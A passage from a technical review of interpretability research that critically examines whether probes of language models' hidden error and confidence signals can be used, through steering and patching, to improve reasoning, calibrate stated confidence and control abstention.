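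Oddly, the 72B model has the highest AUROC but solved fewer problems than the 3B model from the same family. One possible reason is the 512-token limit that the paper lists for some of its chains of thought. If long solutions reached that limit, some of the traces marked wrong were only unfinished, and a probe on the last token could easily distinguish a cut-off solution from a complete one. The paper does not report how many traces this affected.

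On the 3B model, Yuan and colleagues also probed the hidden state at the end of the first reasoning step. The probe's AUROC was 0.787, compared with 0.590 for a classifier that used only the words of that step. They conclude that the model has a hidden error signal almost from the start. They also say that the first step gives 98% of the full trace's performance, but that percentage is relative to the full-trace AUROC of 0.800 on the 89 traces in this test, not the headline 0.95.

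The comparison with the text was uneven. The classifier saw only the first step, whereas attention can bring information about the whole problem into the hidden state at the end of that step. A hidden state that represented only the problem's difficulty could therefore outperform the classifier before the model had made any error.

A better text classifier can also come much closer to a probe. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, built one from eleven features of complete reasoning traces, such as how often the model checks its work or backtracks. It reached an AUROC of 0.78 on a 4B Qwen3 model and 0.77 on an 8B one, while their probe reached 0.81 on both. The probe's advantage was statistically clear but smaller than the 0.05 minimum they had set in advance. The study used different models and longer traces,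 so it doesn't disprove the gap that Yuan and colleagues found, but it suggests that the text often contains more information than their classifier detected.

### Hard problems and bad attempts

A probe can get a high AUROC just by recognizing hard problems. Suppose that half the problems are easy and the model solves 95% of them, while the other half are hard and it solves 10%. A probe that gives every hard problem the same high error score and every easy one the same low score, whatever the model writes, will have an AUROC of 0.93. But it will give every attempt at the same problem the same score, so using it to choose among them is no better than choosing at random.

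Yuan and colleagues checked for this by having four models attempt each of 50 problems five times. They kept the problems with both right and wrong attempts, and compared the probe's scores for the two. For the 3B model, 18 problems qualified. The average error score was 0.481 for wrong attempts and 0.278 for right ones, a difference of 0.55 standard deviations (d = 0.55).

An effect size can be converted into an AUROC if the scores in both groups follow normal distributions with equal variance. Take a random wrong attempt and a random right one. In units of the standard deviation, the difference between their scores has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √2, so the probability that the wrong attempt scores higher is

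AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For d = 0.55 this gives about 0.65. The same calculation gives 0.67 for the 7B Qwen model (d = 0.63), 0.69 for Llama (d = 0.69) and 0.54 for the 14B Qwen model (d = 0.13). The paper's text puts d between 0.55 and 0.83, which disagrees with its own table. For the DeepSeek model, right attempts scored slightly higher than wrong ones, though with only 14 problems this could easily be chance.

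In three of the four main models, then, the probe does pick up some information about the individual attempt, but much less than one would expect from the 0.95. This matters for editing too, because if the probe's direction mostly represents difficulty, subtracting it mostly removes the model's representation of that difficulty without making the problem any easier.

The direction also does not seem to represent error in general. The probes that Yuan and colleagues trained on mathematics reached an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.55 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Probes trained on the science questions did somewhat better, at 0.63 to 0.65 in cross-validation.

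### Four attempts to use the signal

Yuan and colleagues tried to improve the answers of the 3B and 7B Qwen models in four ways, two of which did not change the hidden states. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N solutions and the probe picks the one with the lowest error score.

| Model and number of attempts | Random choice | Probe's choice | Most common answer | At least one attempt right |
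|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, 3 attempts | 59% | 58% | 63% | 73% |
| 3B, 8 attempts | 60% | 63% | 67% | 84% |
| 3B, 12 attempts | 56% | 62% | 75% | 88% |
| 7B, 3 attempts | 71% | 71% | 71% | 84% |
| 7B, 8 attempts | 70% | 73% | 76% | 91% |
| 7B, 12 attempts | 72% | 70% | 75% | 91% |

The last column shows that the attempts usually included a right answer, but the probe was little better than chance at picking it. This is roughly what the within-problem AUROC predicts. The choice only matters when some attempts are right and others wrong, which was true of 18 of 50 problems for the 3B model in the earlier test. If the probe picks the right attempt from a mixed pair 65% of the time instead of 50%, overall accuracy rises by about 5 percentage points. The measured differences from random choice ranged from −1 to +6 points for the 3B model and from −2 to +3 for the 7B model.

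In the self-correction test, each model was told to review its solution and correct any errors. Retrying every problem lowered accuracy by 3 points in both models, and using the probe to choose between the first and second answers left accuracy unchanged. Retrying only the wrong answers, which requires the answer key, raised accuracy by just 1 point. Even a perfect error signal would therefore have gained almost nothing here, so the result mainly shows how poorly these models revise their own work.

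Steering edits the error signal directly. The researchers used the probe's weight vector as the error direction. As the model wrote, they subtracted the hidden state's component along this direction, multiplied by a strength a. Setting a = 1 removes the component, but they went well beyond that. At a = 8, the component points the other way and is seven times its original size.

| Strength a | 3B accuracy | 7B accuracy |
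|---|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | 53% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 60% |
| 1 | 55% | 61% |
| 2 | 55% | 62% |
| 5 | 56% | 60% |
| 8 | 47% | 64% |

These results make a large improvement from this direction unlikely, but we can't tell from them whether there is a small improvement or none. Even on all 200 problems in the paper's evaluation set, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The paper also doesn't compare this direction with a random one, so we can't tell whether the 3B model's drop at the highest strength has anything to do with error.

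The edit may also have removed a somewhat different direction from the one the probe read. The paper's simplified code trains the probe on standardized hidden states, in which every number has been rescaled to the same spread, but its steering function applies the probe's weights to the original states without adjusting them for the rescaling. The full experiments may have done the same.

Yuan and colleagues consider activation patching their strongest test of causality. They ran it on problems that the model solved only some of the time. They took hidden states from a correct solution and put them into a new run, either replacing the run's own states or blending the two. They also tried subtracting the error direction on the same problems.

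| Edit | 3B accuracy | 7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 33% |
| Replace with the correct run's states | 35% | 33% |
| Blend in 30% of the correct states | 52% | 20% |
| Blend in 50% | 0% | 7% |
| Subtract error direction, a = 0.5 | 65% | 47% |
| Subtract error direction, a = 2 | 61% | 47% |

The paper doesn't state the number of problems, but the percentages fit 23 for the 3B model and 15 for the 7B model. If so, subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model from 5 correct answers to 7. That gain could easily be chance, particularly on problems selected because the model's answers to them vary. Still, this edit targets the error signal most directly, and the paper's discussion doesn't address the gain.

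The paper puts more weight on the collapse after blending. However, full replacement did less damage than a half-and-half blend, which suggests that the blended states broke the model for reasons unrelated to error. Two solutions to the same problem also differ in their text, so a token in one has no exact counterpart in the other. A hidden state from the correct solution carries information about that solution's wording and progress, so the error signal is only a small part of what changes.

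In these experiments, one way of finding an error direction gave no large benefit in two models. The signal may still have a causal role, and reasoning may still be localized enough for some edit to improve it.

### A wider search in a small model

In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with only 3 million parameters, which let them test far more directions and locations than would be practical in a large model. The model plays ChainSearch, a game in which it gets six numbers and a target, and has to combine some of the numbers with the four basic operations to reach the target. Each move replaces two numbers with their result. The model can also write BACK to return to an earlier state.

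For example, with the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, one solution starts with 6 × 75 = 450. It then goes back and reaches the target with 10 × 50 − 75.

Every intermediate state in the game has an exact label: whether any sequence of legal moves still leads from it to the target. In ordinary mathematics it is much harder to say where a solution went wrong. Even in the game, it can be hard to tell by eye whether a state is a dead end. The paper describes the state after 6 × 75 as one, but the target can still be reached, since 10 ÷ 10 = 1, 3 − 1 = 2, 50 ÷ 2 = 25 and 450 − 25 = 425. This mistake is in an illustration and doesn't mean that the computed labels are wrong.

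After training, the model solved 71% of new problems. Early in a trace, probes on its hidden states could predict better than chance whether the final answer would be correct, and their AUROC rose to about 0.94 by the end. Nwadike and colleagues then built directions from probe weights, from mean differences and by direct optimization. Direct optimization keeps the model's weights fixed and searches for the vector that most raises the probability of a correct final answer when added to an activation.

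The optimized vector is the most important of these for editing because the optimization searches directly for an effect on correctness. A probe finds a direction that predicts correctness but may not affect it.

The researchers steered the model at the attention heads, where the directions were most stable, and compared its answers to 256 test problems with the unsteered ones. At its best, mean-difference steering corrected 5 wrong answers and spoiled 4 right ones. The optimized vector corrected 5 and spoiled 3, while probe directions applied at all 22 available heads corrected 3 and spoiled 7. Changing the strength, location or sign of the edit did not reliably improve the results. More frequent steering changed more answers, mostly for the worse.

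The edits changed how long the traces were, how often the model backtracked, and whether its final expression was readable, but they did not improve its play. A readable correctness signal may therefore not offer a way to improve reasoning. The evidence for this is stronger here than in the mathematics experiments, because the researchers tried 236 settings and compared the same problems with and without steering.

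It still leaves some possibilities open. The optimization held the model's own earlier moves fixed and adjusted the vector to make a correct expression likely after them. If those moves were wrong, this trained the vector to produce an answer that didn't follow from them. The optimization never trained the vector to improve the moves themselves, which was necessary when the model started a new solution.

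Each vector was also the same for every problem, although one problem requires the model to multiply 10 by 50 and another to add 5 and 7. A fixed vector can make the model go back more often or prefer multiplication, but it can't contain the right pair of numbers for each case. This may explain the failure more simply than anything special about how models represent correctness. ROME, by contrast, computes a new update for every fact, and each update encodes the desired answer.

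### Detecting an error is different from predicting failure

In the experiments so far, a probe had to predict whether a solution would end in a wrong answer. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) separated predicting a wrong answer from detecting that an error is present. They wrote arithmetic problems with two to four steps and gave models the same problem with either a correct or a wrong earlier answer filled in. The wrong answers included results that were one too large, ten times too large, or in the wrong unit.

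Each problem appears in both forms, so probes can't infer the label from its difficulty. They detected the wrong answers with an AUROC above 0.98 in four models, one of which was tested in two modes. Among the prompts with a wrong answer, however, the same probes couldn't predict whether the error would make an otherwise correct final answer wrong (AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53).

The probes may be detecting something fairly superficial. Token vectors averaged over the whole prompt, taken before the first layer, gave an AUROC of about 0.91, so much of the information needed to detect an error is in the written numbers alone. But a probe trained on four types of error detected the fifth with an AUROC of at least 0.916, which is hard to explain if the probe only recognizes a few specific numbers.

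The probe's failure to predict the outcome is also less certain than the even scores suggest. In their standard modes, the models solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems, so there were few right answers for an error to spoil. But it makes sense that a probe could detect an error without predicting whether the model will recover. If it gives nearly the maximum score to every prompt with an error, it can't rank those prompts by outcome.

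Goel and colleagues then used the probe to trigger attempts at correction. On 65 problems with a 3B Qwen model, telling the model to recheck its work made no difference. Regenerating the earlier step suspected of being wrong corrected 21 answers but made 16 correct ones wrong. Sampling four continuations and choosing the one with the lowest error score corrected 4 answers and made 1 correct answer wrong. On Llama 3.1 8B, the same method corrected 4 and made none wrong.

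Regenerating the earlier step cut the share of problems on which the alarm went off from nearly all to between 32% and 39%, without a matching gain in accuracy. Goel and colleagues take this as evidence that the signal is not the immediate cause of the wrong answers. But their interventions changed the text and never edited the hidden states directly, and they say they have shown only that the signal can be decoded.

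A probe that predicts wrong answers well may still group together failures that need different repairs. Subhnil and colleagues sorted wrong solutions by restarting the model from various points in each one, usually 8 or 16 times per point, and counting how often it reached the right answer. Some problems were too hard for the model from the start. Other solutions began well but reached a step after which almost every continuation failed. The rest were recoverable to the end, so another attempt might well have worked.

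| Wrong solutions the probe rated as probably correct | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Problem beyond the model from the start | 72% | 80% |
| Solution became unrecoverable partway | 71% | 81% |
| Solution recoverable to the end | 49% | 47% |

The probe was best at detecting failures that a simple retry could fix. It missed most cases in which a single step had ruined a promising solution, although a targeted correction would help most in those cases.

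To correct such a case, an editor has to know which step to change. A probe trained on the 4B model to find this step was within two steps of the right place 46.3% of the time. A rule that predicts a late step based only on the solution's length did slightly better, at 46.9%. Averaging five probes slightly outperformed the rule under one training setup. The labels are noisy because they depend on a limited number of restarts, so the hidden states may contain the location in a form that these probes could not learn.

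A probe trained differently on the same hidden states reversed one of the findings. It gave worse scores to solutions that became unrecoverable than to recoverable ones, whereas the first probe did the opposite. There may be no single error signal to edit. Steering along a probe's direction tests one of several possible summaries of what might be going wrong.

### Steering that did raise accuracy

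Some edits have improved reasoning. In *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons*, Dong, Yan and colleagues (2026) steered a 1.7B Qwen3 model with a method called AdaRAS and reported higher accuracy on all ten of their mathematics and programming tests.

AdaRAS compares right and wrong solutions to the same problems, so that difficulty largely cancels out. For each neuron, meaning a single number inside an MLP block, it averages the activation over each whole solution, then subtracts the average for wrong solutions from the average for right ones. Among neurons whose average is positive in one group and negative in the other, it selects the 50 with the largest differences, about 0.03% of the total. During a new run, it pushes these neurons towards their values in correct solutions, but only if a separate classifier predicts from the prompt that the model will fail.

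The number of problems solved, worked out from the paper's percentages, gives a sense of the gains:

| Test | Problems | Solved without steering | Solved with AdaRAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23 | 11 | 14 |
| AIME 2025 | 22 | 9 | 12 |
| AIME-Extend | 150 | 71 | 79 |
| AMC-12 | 91 | 60 | 64 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 424 | 432 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1,165 | 1,175 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 149 | 115 | 118 |
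| MBPP (programming) | 378 | 260 | 273 |

The paper emphasizes gains of more than 13 percentage points on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, but each gain represents three more problems solved. The pattern across tests is more convincing than any one result. On the two AIME tests, steering randomly chosen neurons lowered the number of problems solved to 8 and 6, so the choice of neurons seems to matter.

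Dong and colleagues also steered neurons selected by the weights of a probe that predicts correctness. They call this approach unstable because it did worse than no steering on AIME 2024, but it raised accuracy on eight of the ten tests and left one unchanged. Although most of these gains were small, they suggest that a probe for correctness can sometimes identify something worth editing, despite Yuan and colleagues' negative result.

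How much AdaRAS helps depends on how the model generates its answers. The main experiments used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. On a 4B Qwen3 reasoning model, AdaRAS raised greedy accuracy from 57% to 65% on AIME 2024 and from 64% to 77% on AIME 2025. With the model's recommended random sampling, averaged over four runs, accuracy rose only from 60.9% to 62.0% and from 75.0% to 76.1%. Without steering, the model did better with sampling than with greedy decoding, so part of the gain under greedy decoding may come from repairing problems that greedy decoding causes.

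It is also unclear whether AdaRAS edits a sign of correctness or habits that tend to produce correct answers. In one example, the unsteered model found the right formula for a geometry problem but ignored a limit on one of the lengths, while the steered model checked it. Averages over whole solutions would reflect a habit of checking just as well as an error signal. Steering neurons selected on AIME also improved programming scores, which fits a general habit better than a sign that a particular calculation has failed. Longer reasoning alone does not explain the change, because responses became shorter on most tests.

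Dong and colleagues showed that activation edits can improve reasoning somewhat, but they didn't measure whether steering changed the model's internal estimate of error, so it's unclear whether the edits work through the signal that Yuan and colleagues read. Predicting failure did help them choose when to steer. Without the classifier that made those predictions, the totals on the two AIME tests fell from 14 to 13 and from 12 to 10.

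The edited behaviour is easier to identify in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Valentino, Kim and colleagues, 2025). The model has to judge whether a conclusion follows from two premises, regardless of content. Models tend to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions and reject valid ones with absurd conclusions. The researchers steered activations at different strengths along the direction from the mean activation for wrong judgements to the mean for correct ones.

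For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the best setting raised accuracy from 58% to 74% and nearly removed the influence of content. But this setting had a strength of −0.9, so it pushed the hidden states away from those that had led to correct judgements, as did the best setting for a 7B Qwen model. If the direction represented correctness, a positive strength should have worked best.

Valentino and colleagues found that negative steering strengths generally improved accuracy on valid arguments and positive ones on invalid arguments. The vector seems to control how readily the model answers "valid". Steering with it helps a model that gives that answer too often or too rarely, but for a 3B Llama model no fixed strength improved on the unsteered accuracy of 78%.

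The K-CAST method chooses the sign of the steering vector separately for each argument. It compares the model's current hidden state with stored states from arguments whose validity is known. If most of the nearest stored states came from valid arguments, it steers the model towards "valid", and otherwise towards "invalid". This raised the 3B model's accuracy to 93%.

Here researchers did use a readable internal signal to correct a model's errors. The hidden states contained better information about validity than the model's answers did, and steering brought the answers into line with it. But the signal was the answer itself. Because there are only two options, K-CAST can supply the right one, much as an editor supplies a new fact. A signal that 7,800 litres is wrong isn't enough to correct the error, because it doesn't include the right figure, 1,820.

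The vectors from the fixed-strength experiments had mixed effects on other reasoning tasks. On ProntoQA, a test of deductions from several premises, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 53.6% for the 1B Llama model but fell from 62.2% to 52.2% for a 9B Gemma model. You would expect this if the edit corrects a bias in one kind of judgement without improving the model's reasoning in general.

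## What changes when a model's confidence is edited?

A model has only a few possible outputs when it reports its confidence or declines to answer, so an editor can choose which one to favour without solving the problem. This makes confidence an easier case for showing that changing a process state can change a model's output. Much of the evidence concerns verbal confidence, the rating a model gives when a prompt asks how likely its answer is to be right.

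### How a model arrives at a confidence rating

A model could compute a confidence rating from the question and its answer only when a prompt asks for one, or it could assess each answer as soon as it finishes answering and retrieve that assessment if asked. Kumaran and colleagues used a series of edits to distinguish these possibilities in Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. After the model answered a set of trivia questions, they gave it a second prompt containing a question, its answer, a line break and a request to choose one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with "Confidence:", where the model produced its rating.

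The hidden state at the line break can't contain information about the request that follows. If an edit to this state changes the rating, the model must have assessed its answer before the request appeared.

The researchers made four kinds of edit, each at one token and one layer:

- **Steering.** They averaged the hidden states for 25 questions with the highest ratings and subtracted the average for 25 with the lowest. The model had answered all 50 correctly, so the direction could not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. They added or subtracted it at 6% or 15% of the hidden state's usual length.
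- **Patching.** They replaced the vectors for the answer's tokens with averages, which hid the answer from the model and reduced its confidence to the lowest class. They then restored one hidden state from the intact run.
- **Ablation.** They replaced a hidden state with its average over 100 other questions, half with high ratings and half with low ones.
- **Swapping.** They took a hidden state from a question with a high rating and put it into a run on a different question with a low rating, or the reverse.

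| Edit | At the line break | At the final colon | At the token after the line break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Rating rises or falls as intended, most at layers 21–25 | Same, most at layers 30–35 | No effect |
| Patching | Partial recovery, peaking at layer 25 | Almost full recovery after layer 30 | No recovery |
| Ablation | Partial disruption, peaking at layer 25 | Partial disruption after layer 30 | No effect |
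| Swapping | Rating moves towards that of the other question, most at layer 26 | Same, at later layers | No effect |

Swapping states gives the best evidence that the state at the line break represents confidence and not just the content of the answer. The two questions have different answers, so if the state represented only content, swapping it should disrupt the rating in no particular direction. As a control, Kumaran and colleagues also swapped states between questions with similar ratings, which changed the ratings much less.

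Probe results can be misleading, as the last column of the table shows. Probes could read the model's confidence at the token after the line break, but no edit there affected the rating. Later computation apparently doesn't use the information from that token. By the researchers' measurements, their edits disturbed both tokens about equally and mostly stayed within the range of states the model produces on its own, so general damage doesn't explain the difference.

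They traced the route from answer to rating by blocking attention between chosen tokens and counting how many ratings changed. The prompt for this test was shorter and asked for a number from 0 to 9. Blocking the final colon's attention to the question and the answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking its attention to the token after the line break. Blocking its attention to the line break itself changed up to 21%, with the largest effect around layers 30 to 36. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20%, with the effect peaking earlier, around layers 22 to 28. The assessment therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

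The effect was 21% against a background of 10%, so information may also travel by other routes. With the original, longer prompt, blocking attention from the colon to the line break had no effect, probably because the information could travel through the hundred or more tokens in between. Kumaran and colleagues call this kind of retrieval the dominant mechanism rather than the only one.

The rating also reflects more than the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer. Six measures of those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in ratings, and the hidden state at the line break explained a further 38%. Edits to the last token before the answer, where the model predicts the answer's first word, did not change the rating.

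The line break played the same role in a 7B Qwen model, and also on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, patching and swapping worked at the line break but ablation had no effect, probably because the chain of thought carried the same information elsewhere.

All these edits came after the model had written its answer, so they could change only the rating. Before any steering, Gemma's ratings predicted whether its answers were right with an AUROC of 0.71. Raising or lowering all the ratings makes the model sound more or less certain but gives a user no new information about which answers to trust.

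### The same token in error detection

A model's internal assessment of an answer would be more useful if the model could use it to find its own mistakes. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma 3 27B its own answers to 7,227 trivia questions, asked whether each was correct, and then asked for a second answer. The model labeled 98% of its right answers correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% on the second attempt, a larger gain than Yuan and colleagues achieved with self-correction in mathematics.

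A probe on the hidden state at the line break predicted which wrong answers the model was about to reject, with an AUROC of 0.89. For the same answers, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74, and the probability of the answer's words was no better than guessing.

To test whether this state affects the verdict, the researchers again hid the answer by replacing its token vectors with averages. They measured error detection with d′, which compares how often the model accepts right and wrong answers:

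d′ = Φ⁻¹(share of right answers accepted) − Φ⁻¹(share of wrong answers accepted)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If the model accepts both kinds equally often, d′ is 0. Acceptance rates of 98% and 68% give a d′ of about 1.6.

On the 1,000 questions in the patching experiment, hiding the answer lowered d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring only the line break's hidden state at layer 30 raised it to 0.89, recovering 74% of the loss. Restoring the last token of the prompt, where the model gives its verdict, recovered all of the loss at layer 35. But as with confidence ratings, restoring the token right after the line break had no effect, although a probe could decode the verdict there too.

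The state at the line break is sufficient for most of the model's error detection, but not necessary. Ablating it alone had almost no effect, because the last token of the answer carries similar information. At layer 27, ablating that token alone left d′ at 0.82, while ablating both lowered it to 0.31. Removing the signal would therefore require edits in more than one place.

The same state also contains some information about which errors the model can correct. In the main experiment, the model changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the new answers were right. A probe on the line break predicted which of the new answers were right, with an AUROC of 0.614. Stated confidence (0.524) and the other outputs the researchers tried predicted this at close to chance.

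The prediction was better in other tests. The AUROC was 0.774 in the 7B Qwen model and between 0.813 and 0.858 when Gemma checked wrong answers that the researchers supplied. Checking supplied answers is probably an easier test, because the model may just replace the false answer with one it would have given anyway. An AUROC of 0.614 on the model's own mistakes is a weak basis for deciding when to retry.

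Patching in this study restored the model's verdict on an answer. The study did not test whether editing the line break could improve the second answer, so the link to correction is still only predictive.

### From confidence to declining an answer

A model's confidence might affect the ratings it gives without affecting what it does. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this by letting models abstain. They turned factual questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. In the first round, the models had to choose an answer. In the second, they could also choose a fifth option to abstain, and the prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did.

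The researchers measured a model's confidence in the first round as the probability it gave to its chosen option, rescaled to match its accuracy on other questions. In OpenAI's GPT-4o, this confidence predicted abstention in the second round far better than the question's difficulty or wording did. When confidence was 10 percentage points higher, the model was about 12 points less likely to abstain. At about 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

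To get causal evidence, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B. They took 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak. The model had again answered all 50 correctly. They used the difference between the two sets' average hidden states as the steering direction. On 500 new questions, they added this direction to the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, scaled to at most 6% of that hidden state's length.

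Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% in the first case and 53.7% in the second. That looks like a small cost, but the model was answering far more questions. Multiplying accuracy by the share of questions answered gives the outcome for every 100 questions:

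| Outcome per 100 questions | Pushed towards low confidence | Pushed towards high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains | 66.5 | 7.0 |
| Right answer | 19.8 | 49.9 |
| Wrong answer | 13.7 | 43.1 |

From the low-confidence extreme to the high-confidence one, the model gives 59.5 more answers per 100 questions, 30.1 right and 29.4 wrong. About half of the extra answers are right, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the model evidently had some knowledge relevant to questions it was leaving unanswered. But if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, pushing the model towards high confidence makes it less useful.

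The figures also show that the model's confidence was a poor guide to which questions it would get right. Under low-confidence steering, the model answered a third of the questions and was right on 59% of those, compared with about 51% for the additional answers. Similarly, in a separate measurement, a probe on Gemma's hidden state before the answer separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59. The steering figures are totals, so they can't show whether steering also changed some of the answers.

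Steering could reduce abstention by raising the model's confidence in the available answers, or by changing its decision rule so that it requires less confidence to answer. Kumaran and colleagues separated these two effects with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much steering changes an intermediate quantity and how much that quantity changes the outcome, then multiplies the two estimates. Each unit of steering strength lowered the log-odds of abstaining by 0.82 in total. The change in confidence accounted for 0.55 of this reduction (67.1%), and the change in the decision rule for 0.22 (26.2%).

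The 67.1% is weaker evidence than it seems. The analysis measures confidence as the change in the best answer's probability minus the change in the abstention option's probability. But the model abstains when the abstention option is the most probable, so this measure is nearly the same thing as the decision. The steering direction raises a similar doubt. It comes from questions that differ in how much the model preferred answering to abstaining, so it could represent a general readiness to answer as well as confidence in a particular answer.

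Results from the first round strengthen the case for confidence. The models could not abstain in that round, yet their confidence still predicted what they did later. The ratings they gave when shown their own first-round answers also helped predict when they would abstain, in all four models tested and after the researchers had accounted for the probabilities. These ratings were nonetheless worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, so a signal can be closely tied to a model's behaviour without accurately showing whether its answers are right.

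Changing the instructions also alters how much confidence a model requires before it answers, though imprecisely. The researchers told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence exceeded a stated threshold. When its measured confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. The same prompt had little effect on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had to try 20 paraphrases to find wording that Gemma followed more reliably.

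### Steering towards "unknown"

In 2024, Ferrando and colleagues showed that editing how a model represents whether it recognizes a name could make it invent details or refuse to answer. They found the directions for known and unknown names with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a hidden state into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. In the smaller Gemma 2 model, pushing the hidden state towards "unknown" made the model refuse almost every time. Pushing it towards "known" reduced refusals only slightly, but removing the "unknown" direction from the weights reduced them sharply.

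The edits also interfered with recall. Some attention heads in the later layers normally extract facts about a name from the hidden state at its last token. Ferrando and colleagues found that these heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering a known name towards "unknown" reduced this attention, and steering an unknown name towards "known" increased it. The first edit can therefore stop a model from retrieving a fact it has. The second makes the heads attend more to a name the model has no facts about, which may be why the model invents some.

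These edits were strong, about twice the length of the hidden state, but equally strong random directions from the same autoencoder did not have the same effect. The effects were smaller in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and in a Llama model. In a separate search, the researchers found a component in an older Gemma chat model that responds to text about undisclosed or uncertain information. This component predicted errors before the model answered, with an AUROC of 0.73.

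If steering a model towards "unknown" makes it abstain, the value of the steering depends on which answers it removes. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) examined this in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, which mainly compares directions for detecting a property with directions for changing it. They gave three models 4,000 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions, and allowed them to reply "I don't know". Each model answered each question once by always choosing the most probable token and five times by random sampling.

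The samples were used to sort the wrong answers. When none of the six answers was right, the error counted as uncertain if the model repeated its main answer in at most two of the five samples, and as confident if it did so in at least four. In a third, small group, the main answer was wrong but at least one sample was right, so the model could produce the correct answer.

Sadeghi and Becker then computed a mean-difference direction from questions with no right answer among the six to questions with at least one, and steered every question towards the first group. This table shows how many more answers became abstentions, in percentage points:

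| Model | Uncertain errors | Confident errors | Right answers | Uncertain errors, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +44 | +5 | +7 | +7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | +30 | +4 | +3 | +9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +18 | +2 | +1 | +1 |

The researchers set the random direction's strength so that it changed the models' predictions on neutral text by the same amount as the "unknown" direction did. The "unknown" direction still produced many more abstentions, so this increase is specific to it. Its greater effect on uncertain errors is less specific, because the random direction also affected them far more than confident errors when the researchers increased its strength. Answers that a model holds weakly seem to change under almost any edit.

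Confident errors are the more serious problem because users can't detect them from the model's wording or by asking again. They were also more common in Gemma. Steering lost only 5 of Gemma's 644 right answers, but it removed only about 12 of the 576 confident errors, compared with about 59 of the 328 uncertain ones.

Steering also corrected very few errors. Among questions a model got wrong but could have answered correctly, steering in the "unknown" direction corrected 11% in Llama and 3% in each of the other two models. The groups contained 71, 33 and 35 questions, so it corrected about eight answers in Llama and one in each of the others. Steering in a random direction corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. Sadeghi and Becker conclude that steering in either direction changed a few answers that were nearly tied with an alternative and did not help the models retrieve facts.

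The direction may partly represent abstention. The model had already abstained on 68% to 92% of the questions with no right answer. The average difference therefore separates questions the model would decline from questions it would answer correctly, more than it separates errors from right answers.

One way to protect right answers is to steer only when a probe indicates that the model probably can't answer the question. In Llama, this gate cut the loss of right answers from 7 points to 2 and kept 65% of the additional abstentions on uncertain errors. In Qwen, it cut the loss from 3 points to 0.8 and kept 84% of those abstentions. In Gemma, it kept 95%, but there was little loss to prevent. The researchers had decided in advance that a successful gate should keep at least 80% of the additional abstentions and cut the loss of right answers by at least half, and the gate met that standard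 only in Qwen.

A simpler gate used only the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer, not its hidden states. It met the standard in Llama but not in Qwen or Gemma, so neither gate was clearly better. The probe gate did beat steering every question more gently. For the same loss of right answers, it turned more uncertain errors into abstentions in all three models: 29 points against 25 in Llama, 25 against 12 in Qwen and 17 against 15 in Gemma.

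### Making stated confidence match accuracy

With abstention, a model can only answer or decline. A numerical confidence rating could give the user more information, but only if it matches the model's accuracy, so that answers rated at 80% are right about 80% of the time. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, used editing to bring stated confidence closer to accuracy.

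They first looked for accuracy and stated confidence separately in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One prompt gave a model a problem to solve and did not mention confidence, and a probe on the model's hidden states predicted how often it would be right over 50 attempts. A second prompt asked the model only to rate its chance of solving the problem, and a second probe predicted that rating. In the 7B Qwen model, the weight vectors of the two probes were almost perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04 at every layer.

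For an editor, this would mean that the two can change independently. Suppose that w is the direction of the accuracy probe and v the direction for stated confidence, both with length one. Steering along v changes the accuracy probe's reading to

w·(h + a·v) = w·h + a·(w·v)

The last term is the only change, and it is almost zero when w and v are perpendicular. In that case, the edit would change the model's stated confidence but not its internal estimate of its accuracy.

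However, the separation depends on how you define the directions. When Miao and Ungar used mean differences instead of probe weights, the cosine reached 0.26 with the prompt that asked only for a rating. With a prompt that asked for both a rating and a solution, it fell as low as −0.63, so pushing the model towards higher stated confidence would also push it towards states associated with wrong answers.

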